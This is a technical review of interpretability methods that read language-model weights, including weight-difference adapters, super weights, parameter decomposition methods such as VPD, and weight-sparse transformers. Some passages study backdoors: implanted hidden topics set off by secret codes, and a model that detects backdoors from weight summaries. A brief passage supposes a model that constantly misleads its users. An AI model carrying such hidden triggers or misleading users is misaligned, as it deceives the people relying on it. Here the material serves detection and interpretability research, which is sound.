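Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe in words how it has changed. They first made 4,760 rank-1 weight changes, each of which gave the model a favourite topic, such as basketball. The model mentioned the topic only if the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the describing adapter on 4,660 of these changes, using the question "What topic were you trained on?", and tested it on the remaining 100. They trained a second adapter to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories.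 A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, with these results for Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Question alone, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter did well on its own kind of change and was almost useless on the other. The first adapter could name the topic without the code, and it scored 4.66 even when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. But when Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the code, it got 0 of 100 right in each of five models. They suggest that this may be like recovering a password from a program that stores only a scrambled version of it. Such a program can check a password without containing it in readable form.

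The method recovers a rule's effect but not its condition, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to read the weights as rules. A correct description also doesn't explain how the weights produce the behaviour. Goel and colleagues do not know whether the adapter interprets the weights or the activations that result from them.

Several projects extended the approach in 2026. *WaXup* averages the weights of different fine-tuned models to create more training examples, and *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* looks for unintended changes.

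*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) comes closer to reading the weights themselves. A language model read a one-page summary of each weight change and judged whether the change contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. It flagged 40 of the 47 changes with backdoors and none of the 80 clean ones. It flagged none of the 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, although it caught 41 of them when given a comparison of the models' outputs. These adapters changed only attention weights, and one of the summary's main tables was empty because it covered only an MLP. A clean result is therefore reassuring only if the summary covers all the weights that changed.

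### Super weights

Yu and colleagues (2024) identified "super weights", single parameters whose removal ruins a language model. These look like the most extreme case of locality. When Subramanian and colleagues set the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for OLMo-7B to zero, the model's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In nats, the loss rose from 2.3 to 10.6, while a model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. The same happened in four other models whose super weights Yu and colleagues had listed. In five further models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights instead, which had no measurable effect, so size alone does not identify a super weight.

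Super weights seem to produce very large activations that stay nearly the same whatever the input. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions in the weights caused the largest activations in all 1,000 texts tested. The rest of the model apparently depends on these activations.

A parameter can be important without being meaningful. Suppose we multiply the output of the XOR network by one more parameter, $g = 1$. Setting $g$ to 0 makes every output 0, so by ablation $g$ is the most important parameter in the network. But we can't learn from its value which inputs should give 1. A rule needs a condition that separates some inputs from others, and $g$ does not provide one because it scales the output equally for every input.

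Super weights are also a poor place to add new behaviour. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest 100 to 8,192 weights of OLMo-1B on four-option science questions, and accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64%. Most of the 8,192 are probably not super weights in the original sense, so the result is about large weights in general.

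The changes that fine-tuning makes seem to have no such critical points. When Subramanian and colleagues froze the 1,000 positions that a LoRA adapter had changed most, accuracy after training was 62.8%, compared with 62.7% without the freeze. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, compared a model's weights before and after such training and found that none had moved by even 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights. A search for a few weights that hold a trained behaviour would probably find nothing in such a model, even if one direction across many weights accounted for most of the change.

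## Splitting trained weights into parts

A task vector represents all the changes from fine-tuning as a single vector in parameter space, which has one axis for each parameter. Parameter decomposition extends this idea to a whole network. It aims to write all the network's parameters as a sum of vectors, called parameter components, that each carry out one mechanism.

### Why split parameters and not activations

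Sparse autoencoders and transcoders work on activations. A transcoder is usually much wider than the layer it imitates, so it can compute things that the layer cannot. Good imitation therefore doesn't show that the layer works the same way, or which weights an engineer should change. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that parameter components avoid this problem. Any selection of components adds up to another setting of the same network's weights, so the explanation cannot rely on computations that the network's architecture can't perform.

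Components can also describe mechanisms that involve more than one direction. Suppose a model represents the time as a clock hand in a plane, and a layer works out the time three hours later by turning the hand 90 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\-1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\-1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

A single component made of these two pieces describes the turn for every time of day. A transcoder that keeps few latents active would tend to use many latents instead, each covering a narrow range of times.

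### Four aims

Goodfire's requirements for a good division amount to four aims for the components $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_C$ of a network's parameters $\theta$:

1. The components add up to $\theta$.
2. On any one input, the network needs only a few of them.
3. On that input, removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is simple.

The first aim alone excludes very little, because adding one leftover vector to any list of vectors can make the sum correct. Even the first two aims together allow a useless answer. Each training text could have its own component, chosen to produce the right output for that text, with a leftover vector to correct the sum. This would be a lookup table of the training data and would reveal nothing about the network. The third aim rules it out, because switching on the components for other texts would spoil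 the output.

The third aim requires testing every combination because components can cancel each other out. For example, if "his" and "her" are otherwise equally likely on some input, and component A adds 5 to the logit for "his" while component B subtracts 5, the two words remain equally likely.

| Components kept | Change in the logit for "his" | Probability of "his" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.5 |
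| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only A | +5 | 0.993 |
| Only B | −5 | 0.007 |

An experimenter who removed both at once would conclude that neither matters. Under the third aim, both count as needed. This also lets researchers combine explanations of different texts. If one text needs A and another does not, a model that keeps everything either text needs should still work on both texts.

We can also use the aims to choose between readings that fit the weights equally well. The small matrix that stored three landmarks in four numbers can be written as a sum of three outer products, one for each fact, or of two, one for each column. In the three-fact reading, each landmark needs only its own piece. The Eiffel Tower returns Paris whether the other two pieces are present, absent or partly present, and the same is true of the other landmarks. In the two-column reading, the Eiffel Tower needs both pieces,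 because Paris and Rome tie without the first. The three-fact reading therefore needs fewer pieces per input. However, it meets the third aim only if we consider just the top answer, because cross-talk from the other facts still changes the scores.

### From APD to VPD

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the first of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in early 2025. Each component was a vector as long as the network's full parameter list. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output, then trained the components so that the few with the largest estimated effects could reproduce the output alone.

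This required a lot of computing resources. For a network with 28 million weights, 10,000 components would contain 280 billion numbers. The estimates were also unreliable because they used gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change. If an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a tiny change to the component responsible has almost no effect, but removing that component could have a large effect.

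Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), from later in 2025, addressed both problems. It split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, and replaced the gradient estimates with removals. A second network predicted how much of each subcomponent could be removed, and training tested these predictions by removing random amounts.

Random removal works in many toy models but can miss the worst combinations. Suppose there are 100 cancelling pairs like A and B, but each component changes the logit by only 0.1. Setting every component to a random strength between 0 and 1 typically shifts the logit by about 0.4, because most of the effects offset one another. Removing only the component in each pair that lowers the logit raises it by 10. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without protection against such choices, a search could find removals that made a language model's output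 worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), includes this search in training. It also discourages subcomponents that have two unrelated functions.

| Method | Parts | How it decides which parts an input needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD | Full parameter vectors | Gradient estimates | High cost and unreliable estimates |
| SPD | Rank-one pieces of single matrices | Predictions tested by random removal | Random removal misses bad combinations |
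| VPD | Rank-one pieces of single matrices | Predictions tested by random removal and by a search for the worst removal | A long enough search still breaks the model |

### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent $u_cv_c^\top$ works like a rank-1 adapter that reads from the direction $v_c$ and writes to the direction $u_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can read features in superposition. The subcomponents and the leftover $\Delta$ add up exactly to the original matrix, and VPD always treats $\Delta$ as unneeded.

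A second network, the causal importance function, receives the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a number $g$ at each position in the text. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent there would not affect the output, and a value of 1 means it must stay. In the main experiment, this network was a transformer with about 540 million parameters, based on its listed dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it was used to study. If the values of $g$ directly controlled the computation, much of it could move into this larger network, which nobody has interpreted.

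VPD prevents this by making $g$ only a lower limit. It keeps each subcomponent at the strength

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength whatever the value of $r$. If $g$ is 0, it can have any strength. VPD sets $r$ at random in one test. In the other, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts $r$ to make the output differ as much as possible from the original model's. To save time, training carries the values of $r$ over from one batch of text to the next and adjusts them three times at each step.

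The loss function has five terms:

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{worst}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{random}} + 0.0002\,L_{\text{few}} + 0.0001\,L_{\text{frequent}} + 10^7 L_\Delta$$

| Term | What it penalises | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{worst}}$ | KL divergence from the original output under the worst strengths found | Any combination of unneeded parts is removable |
| $L_{\text{random}}$ | The same under random strengths | Any combination of unneeded parts is removable |
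| $L_{\text{few}}$ | The sum of $g^p$ over all subcomponents, averaged over positions | Few parts are needed |
| $L_{\text{frequent}}$ | Subcomponents needed at many positions | Each part is simple |
| $L_\Delta$ | The mean squared entry of the leftover | The parts add up to the weights |

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. When $p$ is 2, two subcomponents with an importance of 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.5, less than the penalty of 1 for a single fully needed subcomponent. When $p$ is 0.4, the same two have a total penalty of 1.52. Lowering $p$ therefore pushes each importance towards 0 or 1.

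The frequency term exists because a rank-one matrix can still hold two mechanisms. In some earlier decompositions, a subcomponent did one job when $v_c \cdot x$ was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative, much like the two poles of a gated neuron. If $s_c$ is the sum of $g^p$ for a subcomponent over a batch of text, the term adds $s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$, before averaging over positions. A subcomponent that is fully needed at 1,000 positions adds about 9,967, while two that are each fully needed at 500 positions add about 8,969 in total, so splitting the two jobs gives a slightly lower penalty.

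After training, an optional step groups subcomponents from different matrices into full components if the network tends to need them at the same positions. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used it, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. The step would miss a mechanism whose parts act at different positions, such as a query at one word and a key at another.

### Results on a small language model

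The test model was a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on The Pile, a large collection of text and code. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million parameters, and left out the embedding. The decomposition could use up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still live after training. On average, the model needed about 205 of these live subcomponents, or 2.1%, at each position. The decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model.

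To test the result, the researchers ran the model on new text with different subcomponents in place:

| What remains in the model | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each subcomponent at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
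| Each at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows what percentage of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss. The percentages fall quickly as the loss rises because late training lowers the loss slowly. A loss of 2.94 corresponds to less than an eighth of the training, although the typical probability of the correct token is only about 21% lower than in the original model. When a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4, the resulting loss corresponded to 10% of GPT-4's training, but the two models are too different for a close comparison.

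If the supposedly unneeded subcomponents really had no effect, removing them would leave the loss at about 2.72. Instead it rises to 2.94, so together they still contribute something. The search for the worst removals exposes a bigger problem:

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving every one of the 50,277 tokens equal probability would produce a KL divergence of at most 10.8. Removing the combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents found by a long search therefore makes the model much worse than if it guessed uniformly.

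Some of this fragility may be harmless. A network in superposition contains many small interference effects that normally cancel out, as in the example with 100 pairs, and a search can remove only those that push one way, so they no longer cancel. To limit this, the tests apply the same strengths to every text in a batch, so the search cannot tune them to one text. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, but they want more than they achieved and don't know how much is enough. The third aim is therefore met only for removals that are not chosen too cleverly.

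VPD does better in the comparison with transcoders. With the same number of active parts, it raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, which is to reproduce each layer's output. It had no such advantage over transcoders trained, like VPD, on the model's final output, though these did worse under test conditions that differed from their training. VPD also avoided feature splitting. In four runs with room for very different numbers of subcomponents, 6,500 to 7,000 were live each time (by a slightly different count), while larger transcoders used nearly all their extra latents. The stable count is encouraging, but it does not show that each run finds the same subcomponents.

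The decomposition does not make the description of the whole model much shorter. Each subcomponent of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers and each subcomponent of an MLP matrix contains 3,840, so the live subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. Explaining a single prediction takes fewer numbers, because it involves only a small fraction of the subcomponents at each position.

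### Attention computations that span several heads

If we write the query and key matrices as sums of subcomponents, the attention score for positions $i$ and $j$ becomes a sum over pairs:

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j = \sum_{a,b}\,(v_a \cdot x_i)\,(u_a \cdot u_b)\,(v_b \cdot x_j)$$

Each term resembles a rule. If position $i$ contains the direction $v_a$ and position $j$ contains $v_b$, the score changes by an amount that depends on how well $u_a$ and $u_b$ match. In this model the match also depends on the distance between the positions. The second layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs.

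Each head uses its own section of $u_a$ and $u_b$, and in this layer no query or key subcomponent is confined to one head. The pair with the largest weights makes the model attend to recent tokens, and the model needs both subcomponents at nearly every position. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had a substantial amount of it, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on this behaviour. The behaviour is therefore spread across several heads, although researchers would normally credit it to one "previous-token head", which puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token. The heads seem to divide the work, since they mostly read different information from the tokens they attend to.

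The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair acts at longer distances and directs attention to the last boundary in the text, which could help the model close a bracket or continue a list.

Another group acts almost like a rule of grammar. One query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", while two key subcomponents respond mainly to "it" and "there". Together they make the verb attend to the earlier word in phrases such as "there is" and "it seems". The query subcomponent also responds to the verb in "she is", but it is usually unnecessary there because no key subcomponent matches. But the rule is too broad, because a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

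### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and looked for a small set that preserved this prediction under both random and worst-case removal of the others. They ended up with 150 and used gradients to estimate how strongly each one affected the rest. Two paths contributed most:

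1. At "princess", subcomponents in the first layer's MLP pick up that the word is female. Attention in the last layer copies this information to "lost", as part of its general attention to the previous token.
2. At "lost", subcomponents in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun.

Removing the attention subcomponent at the end of the first path changed the model's top prediction to "his".

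When the researchers repeated the search without testing other removals, only six subcomponents remained, all from these two paths. Running the model with only those six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But keeping some of the other subcomponents and removing the rest could push the probability below 0.0005. The six are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress competing predictions. Even the set of 150 was incomplete, since worst-case removal lowered the probability to 0.443.

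For "The prince lost his crown", the set had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess set. The short version again had six, and these were less specific to one gender. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with the six subcomponents from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". It may therefore predict "his" unless something marks the subject as female.

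The parts in these sets look more like the units in Hinton's family-tree network than like the separate stores of propositions that would have worried Ramsey and colleagues. The parts encode properties, such as being female, that matter for many predictions.

A second circuit allows a small check of whether parts combine predictably. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one MLP subcomponent lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. In log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the two separate removals cause drops of 1.86 and 1.32. If these drops added up, removing both would give a probability of about 0.048, close to the measured 0.046. The effects could have failed to add up because one subcomponent partly acts through the layer that contains the other. This check covers only one pair of subcomponents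 on one prompt.

### Editing a subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent works like a rule, one should be able to keep its condition and change its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but respond little or not at all to colons elsewhere. In one of them, they kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

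A LoRA adapter trained for the same purpose on only 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than this hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

The edit is still informative because, unlike a ROME edit, it changed an identified part of the computation in a predictable way. But the researchers chose this task because the model had a few subcomponents that seemed to deal only with emoticons, and they call the example cherry-picked. Behaviours that depend on many shared subcomponents would probably be harder to edit.

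### Other ways to split weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) developed Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), a method based entirely on gradients. For each input, L3D calculates a gradient that shows how small changes to the parameters would affect the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It then looks for a set of simple directions in parameter space, such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any one input. Moving the weights along one of these directions should change the model's behaviour on only some inputs. L3D recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models almost perfectly. But its directions don't have to add up to the weights, and like APD's estimates, they describe the effects of small changes better than the effects of removing a part completely.

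Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for parts with few connections. Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) approximates a matrix as the product of two matrices that contain mostly zeros:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

Here $h$ is a typical activation vector, written as a row. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a rank-one piece that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. SWD does not need a second network, and one version uses only the weights.

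For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, SWD came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens of text, while the comparison methods needed about a million. SWD circuits for four simple tasks, including choosing the right pronoun, also needed fewer connections than circuits made from transcoders or a modified version of VPD. Results were similar in a 27-billion-parameter model. Exact factorisations with few zeros needed more connections than SWD, so the reduction came from SWD's sparse connections, not from factorisation alone.

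Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small was harder, because the errors built up and the loss reached 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. However, that training changed the model, so explaining the result no longer strictly explains the original weights.

There are two other reasons for caution about SWD. Each piece has few connections, but nothing limits how many pieces are active on one input. The number of connections also depends on the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream, so rotating those coordinates could make a sparse piece dense.

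*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) combines the two approaches by splitting activations and weights together. Its method, ASPD, uses each latent of a sparse autoencoder to also switch one rank-one piece of a weight matrix on or off. ASPD trains the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output, so training does not have to pass through all the later layers. Under this description, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition in which each piece reads the same direction that detects its feature.

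They compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four texts on which the same piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and it had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

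VPD did no better than chance on Gemma and barely better than chance on Qwen. Another test on Qwen measured the effect of removing the pieces that most affected a chosen feature. With ASPD, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when random pieces were removed. With VPD, it was 0.9 times as concentrated.

The developers of a rival method ran these tests, and VPD needs careful tuning for each model. The tests also do not cover everything VPD is meant to do. ASPD drops the requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and that any combination of unneeded pieces can be removed, so its pieces could be easy to describe without being faithful to the computation. But Yan and colleagues also had trouble with VPD, which in its original form did not reproduce a single GPT-2 matrix well enough to enter their comparison of circuits. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence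 that VPD's success on a small model does not yet carry over easily to larger ones.

Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. They recovered parts of a known circuit that identifies who received something in a sentence, including pieces that respond to repeated names. Removing one query piece and one key piece suppressed an attention pattern the circuit depends on. The full decomposition has 442,368 pieces, which contain about a billion numbers, twelve times as many as the original matrices.

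Looking only for the parts behind a chosen behaviour takes less compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) adapts VPD by alternating batches of text that show the behaviour with batches of other text. It doubles the penalty for needing subcomponents on the other text, since fewer of them should be active there.

### From parts to a working explanation

Even a perfect set of subcomponents would not be a complete set of rules. Their effects add up within a matrix, but the nonlinear functions between matrices can make one subcomponent's effect depend on the others. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that their circuit diagrams show only how strongly one part influences another on a particular text. The model's output can't be calculated from such a diagram without also running the model. They have begun to study how subcomponents interact at MLP neurons,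 and early results suggest the interactions are simpler than they could have been. They also lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, although simplicity is one of the four aims.

VPD depends on different inputs needing different parts. It can find parts that are almost always active, as the pair for recent tokens shows. But if the network always needs two mechanisms in the same matrix at exactly the same positions, nothing in the method favors separating them. The mechanisms behind a disposition could therefore be harder to separate than the subcomponents for emoticons. For example, a model that constantly tried to mislead its users might use the same mechanisms in nearly every answer. Text in which the disposition is sometimes absent would help, but researchers would first have to know what to vary.

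## Networks trained to have few weights

Researchers can train a network whose weights are mostly zero, instead of trying to interpret an ordinary network after training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a reader can follow one at a time. The zeros also rule out some of the changes of coordinates that make ordinary weights ambiguous. Rotating the residual stream, for example, would make zero weights nonzero, so a single coordinate of the stream, called a channel, can have its own meaning.

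### Training and pruning

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers with few nonzero weights at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough to keep. They also limited nonzero activations to about one in four.

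They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and channels, and the nonzero weights that connect them. To find it, they gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. Nodes that were switched off were fixed at their average activation. The usual target was a loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to a typical probability of 0.86 for the right answer.

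The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model made it much worse at the task, so the model depended on them.

### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine weights. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
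2. Much later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The query is nearly constant, so the head always looks for an opening mark. It copies the type of mark to the end of the string, where it promotes the matching closing mark.

As a made-up example, suppose the attention score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at 19 other tokens. The softmax gives the opening mark 89% of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for everything else, the head outputs 0.89 or −0.89, and the sign determines the answer.

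This is close to a rule that a programmer might write. But the two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. A full explanation of what these parts do would also have to cover the other 32.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this explanation is right, the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among 10. Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model does make this mistake, and so do dense models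 of similar ability. They could also make the sparse model close a flat list as if it were nested by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it. Correct predictions about new inputs are much better evidence that a model follows a rule than the small size of a circuit is.

### The cost of sparsity

If a model's total number of parameters is fixed, making its weights sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights reduces both circuit size and loss. But Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge.

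Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method is unlikely ever to produce a leading model.

A sparse network takes more space to describe than its number of nonzero weights suggests, because the description must also include their positions. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the positions takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, more than an 8-bit value takes.

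The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the method's main advantage as certainty that interactions are sparse and contain no interference weights. The interactions are sparse by construction, but ruling out interference weights seems too strong, because a remaining weight can still connect nodes that serve several functions. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also did other things, although less than in dense models.

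### Circuits that misstate the computation

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two language tasks, with a weaker result on a third. The circuits also looked readable, but several tests suggested that they did not match what the full model computes.

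One test used a nonsense task in which the right next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that predicted the right word more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible version, in which the right words were "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but there should be no circuit for the nonsense task.

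Other circuits worked differently from the model they came from. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token but still worked because the remaining value channels responded almost only to names. One node was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit.

The most serious problem appeared on new inputs. Drori pruned a model on sentences in which the two people had different genders, so that two rules gave the same answers:

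| Sentence | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| When Leo went to the shop, Mia urged … | him | him |
| When Leo went to the shop, Alex urged … | him | her |

The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these produced a circuit that followed the second rule, so someone reading such a circuit would find a clear rule that the full model does not use.

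The way Drori removed nodes may be part of the explanation. Drori set them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had frozen them at their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori now thinks that averages might have given more faithful ones, though they would also have been larger, with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. One reply to the post reports instead that averages gave smaller circuits. Normalisation may also contribute. Pruning makes the residual stream smaller, and the last normalisation layer then scales it back up, which exaggerates whatever is left. Preventing this made circuits larger. It improved their behaviour on new sentences in one model and worsened it in another.

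Another reply suggests that parts may be cancelling each other out, a problem known from parameter decomposition. It recommends the same remedy, which is to search for the supposedly irrelevant nodes whose removal does the most damage. This would probably expose many of the bad circuits, since they depend on one particular set of nodes being absent.

Drori blames the pruning procedure and does not conclude that sparse training has failed. The bracket circuit supports this view, because the explanation of that circuit correctly predicted errors in the full model. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter standard that allows replacing an irrelevant node's activation with any value it normally takes. So each circuit needs its own test on the unpruned model, preferably with inputs not used for pruning.

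### Describing one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is to study the whole model without pruning it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single MLP weights and asked whether a short description could predict where each weight matters across all the text a model was trained on.

For each weight, they found the places in a text where its removal changed the predictions most. A language model saw these places with eight tokens of context on either side and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true or false at every position. The researchers then kept the weight only where the function was true, and measured what share of the damage this undid (the recovery). They did the same with the weight kept only where the function was false (the inverse).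 The score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse})$$

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004 nats. If the weight is kept only where the function is true and the loss rises by just 0.00004, the recovery is 0.9. If the weight is kept only where the function is false and the loss rises by 0.00038, the inverse is 0.05, and the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the function is true at no more than half of all positions. A function that is true at random positions would score at most about 0.5.

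One weight in the OpenAI model passed with the description "the current token is *import* or *from*". In the same model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. Their descriptions distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers, a distinction that a description of the whole neuron would miss.

A description might fit only the text it came from, so the researchers also tested it on new text. The strictest test used ten separate samples and required a high average score that was clearly above chance.

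| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text. The sparse model's pass rate is 1.6 times the dense model's on the original text and 6.4 times on the strictest test, but the gap stays at about 8 percentage points throughout. Stricter testing lowers both pass rates by a similar amount, which leaves the dense model's near zero.

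The absolute rates are less reliable than the ranking. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models. Each description is also a function limited to simple patterns in nearby tokens, so some of the weights that failed may have a clear role that such a function cannot express. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could also use the previous few tokens.

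Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zeros need no explanation, so most parameters of the sparse models are accounted for. That is true but generous, since only the nonzero weights contribute to the computation, and at least 85% of those failed the strictest test. Also, a description that passes says only when a weight matters, not what effect it has. Goel and colleagues' adapters could name a hidden topic but not its trigger, which is the reverse gap.

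### Bilinear layers

A different design makes weights easier to analyse by changing the nonlinearity. A bilinear layer consists of gated neurons, like those in most current language models, but without the SiLU function:

$$y = P\,[(Wx) \odot (Vx)]$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Every output is now a sum of products of pairs of inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use this to rewrite the layer's output in any chosen direction $u$ as

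$$u \cdot y = x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2$$

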